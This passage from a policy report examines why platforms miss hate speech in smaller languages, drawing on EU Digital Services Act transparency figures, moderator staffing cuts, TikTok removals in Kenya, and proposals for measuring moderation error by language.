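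The interviews show that these problems exist but can't show how much each contributes to missed hate speech. Software design is probably the least important of the three for current models. Most use tokenizers instead of stemmers, and the repaired tokenizer for Amharic and Tigrinya did not improve sentiment classification in Amharic. For languages that people seldom write, or spell in many ways, the shortage of text is real. Quechua has both problems, and a change in company policy would not quickly produce a large written record.

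Data scarcity explains much less for Tamil and Swahili, which have 80 million or more speakers each. A platform with millions of users in a language has more posts than it could ever label, and it can pay speakers for the labels it lacks. Outside researchers may know plenty of speakers but can't get the posts. Missing data also can't explain a shortage of moderators, which was the problem for Spanish in Tonneau and colleagues' simulation. In the larger languages, then, data scarcity seems to result in considerable part from what companies spend and share.

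### Counting reviewers and languages

The most detailed staffing figures come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to publish regular reports on moderation, including the languages their moderators know. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025.

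Adding up the moderators listed for each language overstates the total, because someone who knows three languages may be counted three times. Meta lists all its moderators as proficient in English, but only 4% work exclusively in it. Some of its Spanish and Portuguese reviewers also handle posts from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without assigning them to any language, and X listed more English speakers than it had moderators.

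Social Media Today reported that Meta's total number of EU moderators fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the next report.

Figures for Africa are older and less complete. In January 2023, Sama cut more than 200 moderation jobs in Nairobi, with Hausa and Zulu among the languages most affected, and Meta moved the work to Majorel, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*. That May, 200 moderators from the two firms, covering 14 African languages, met in Nairobi to form a union (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya*). The industry may have covered more languages at the time, since not all its moderators were at the meeting.

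Automated coverage is even harder to establish. The headline of Chamisa's article says fewer than 20 of Africa's 2,000 languages are covered, but the article gives no source for that number. It cites *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025), which found 42 African languages across the documentation of 20 language models. The study did not test the models or examine moderation tools. Developers of several large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, had not clearly documented which languages their models supported.

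The nearest thing to "fewer than 20" in that study is the count for some single models:

| Model | Languages | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 104 | 6 |
| XLM-R | 100 | 8 |
| mT5 | 101 | 14 |
| NLLB-200, a translation model | 200 | 38 |

XLM-R is the most relevant of these because Meta has used it for moderation. But a platform can combine several models, and a language's presence on a list is weak evidence of how well a classifier finds abuse in it. The headline could be roughly right or very wrong. TikTok declined to tell the Christian Science Monitor which African languages its tools cover. Chamisa discloses that he builds moderation software for African languages, so he has a commercial interest in the gap, but his claims about it may still be correct.

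TikTok does publish the number of videos it removes in Kenya, which rose from more than 450,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 884,591 a year later (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it removed 750,185, 99.8% of them before any user reported them (Ngugi, *Commerce and Adult Content Dominate as TikTok Takes Down 750,185 Kenyan Content*, 2026). Only about 1,500 removals therefore followed a report. This could mean that TikTok finds nearly all violating videos before users report them, or that reports seldom lead to removal. Like Facebook's proactive rate in Myanmar, the 99.8% rate leaves out whatever TikTok missed.

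Ngugi also pointed out that the charts showing which rules the videos broke use global data. Witnesses told a Kenyan parliamentary committee that TikTok removes violations in English immediately but often leaves up harassment in Giriama, Dholuo, Kikuyu or Kalenjin. Tech-ish (2026) reported that the committee's inquiry led to the ICT ministry being told to review TikTok's algorithms, with no confirmed timeline.

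### What the companies changed in 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and would act on less severe ones only after a user report. It also raised the confidence threshold for automated removal and relaxed its hate speech rules on immigration and gender. In the United States it began replacing professional fact-checkers with user-written Community Notes.

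Waiting for users to report abuse does the most harm where reporting works badly. About two-thirds of the people in the CDT survey had reported a post, and Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored them. A higher threshold can also affect languages unequally, as Qwen3Guard's loose mode does. Meta's classifiers may behave differently, but any classifier that gives abuse lower scores in one language will miss more of it in that language when the threshold rises. A higher threshold should also reduce wrongful removals, as many Tamil and Arabic speakers wanted.

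Meta wrote in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) that it was still evaluating its practices in Europe in line with the January announcement, and that the Oversight Board had agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes worldwide. Notes need contributors who read the language, so they may work poorly in small communities.

There is little evidence on the effects. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report, cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar which found that Meta's policy changes had cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The figure doesn't show how many of the removals that no longer happened would have been mistakes. On Facebook in the EU, reports of hate speech fell by about 19% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, which suggested that falling use of Facebook might be part of the reason.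 Neither figure is broken down by language.

An Ethiopian journalist told Poynter (2025) that Meta's and X's efforts in the country's languages had not been effective. The interview appeared only three months after Meta's announcement, so the journalist was describing a long-standing problem more than an effect of the new policy.

Meta and TikTok are also replacing moderators with AI. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (November 2026), Elton reported that dismissed workers were fighting the cuts. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok had already made 91% of the EU moderation decisions it filed in late 2025 without human involvement. Replacing reviewers may improve moderation where the classifier is good, but where it is poor, moderation depends mostly on reviewers who read the language, so losing them does more harm. Companies could use what they save on English review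 to pay for reviewers who speak smaller languages, but we can't tell from Meta's staff total whether it has done so.

### Measuring the gap

The DSA already requires very large platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, which is close to what researchers want. In the first reports to use a common format, Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave them by neither language nor country.

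Even the overall figures are hard to interpret. If a platform calculated accuracy, precision and recall from the same sample, the three numbers together reveal what share of that sample broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
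|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |

TikTok's recall seems to come from a sample in which almost everything broke the rules, perhaps because its systems had already selected those videos. It therefore doesn't show that TikTok misses less than Facebook, whose 52% may be more realistic. YouTube's figures are almost exactly what a program that flags nothing would produce, and Snapchat's can't all come from one sample. Breaking these numbers down by language would not make them comparable. Regulators would first have to specify how platforms draw the sample.

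The requirement also covers only the EU's official languages, which include Irish and Maltese but not Arabic, Tamil, Swahili or Quechua. It therefore gives platforms no reason to improve in African languages, which Chamisa hopes European law will push them to do.

Mukherjee and Mathew propose a measure called equalised odds, which compares languages on missed harm and false alarms separately. It divides the lower recall by the higher, does the same with the false-positive rates, and takes the smaller ratio as the score, with 1 meaning equal treatment. In the worked example, the ratios for languages A and B are 0.50 and 0.33, so the score is 0.33. They concede that full equality is practically impossible. They also propose allocating money by risk, giving vulnerable and poorly served communities priority over those with the most users, but tracking a risk index takes considerable resources.

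A reliable audit needs native speakers to label randomly sampled posts. At HateDay's scale of 60,000 judgements per language, this would take 500 hours per language, assuming 30 seconds per judgement. Covering 24 languages would take 12,000 hours, or about two hours from each of Meta's 5,900 EU moderators. The workload is therefore a weak objection for languages in which a company already has reviewers. For other languages, the company would first have to find and train reviewers, but it needs to do that anyway if it wants to hear appeals.

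Evidence from appeals is easier to obtain but biased. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews disputes with platforms, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on (TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*). In some of those cases, it ruled for the user only because the platform never sent the content. People also tend to appeal the decisions they think are most clearly wrong, so the share overturned can't be used as the error rate for all decisions.

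The companies have practical objections to reporting by language. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content and that doing so is impossible for some content. Country figures are a poor substitute in a place like Kenya, where they would combine Swahili, English and Kikuyu. Automatic language detection also makes mistakes. Shahid and colleagues' interviewees found that their collection tools often misidentified mixed-language or romanised text as English. A platform that relied on such software could count the Tamil posts that are hardest to classify as English and report too low an error rate for Tamil.

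Companies are also reluctant to release posts. A TikTok employee told Shahid and colleagues that competition to build language models had made firms more cautious about sharing data, and interviewees acknowledged that privacy was a real concern. The DSA gives researchers a right to some data, but studies cited by Trujillo and colleagues found substantial barriers to using that right. Publishing error counts by language would raise fewer difficulties, because auditors could label the posts inside the company. Disclosure outside the EU is also feasible, since Meta already publishes information about its moderation staff for Türkiye.

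Independent labelling will matter more as platforms automate measurement. Meta plans to use AI to help estimate the prevalence of violating content, starting with its next reports. If the model that estimates prevalence misses the same Oromo slur as the model that removes posts, the published figure will understate how much violating content Oromo speakers see.
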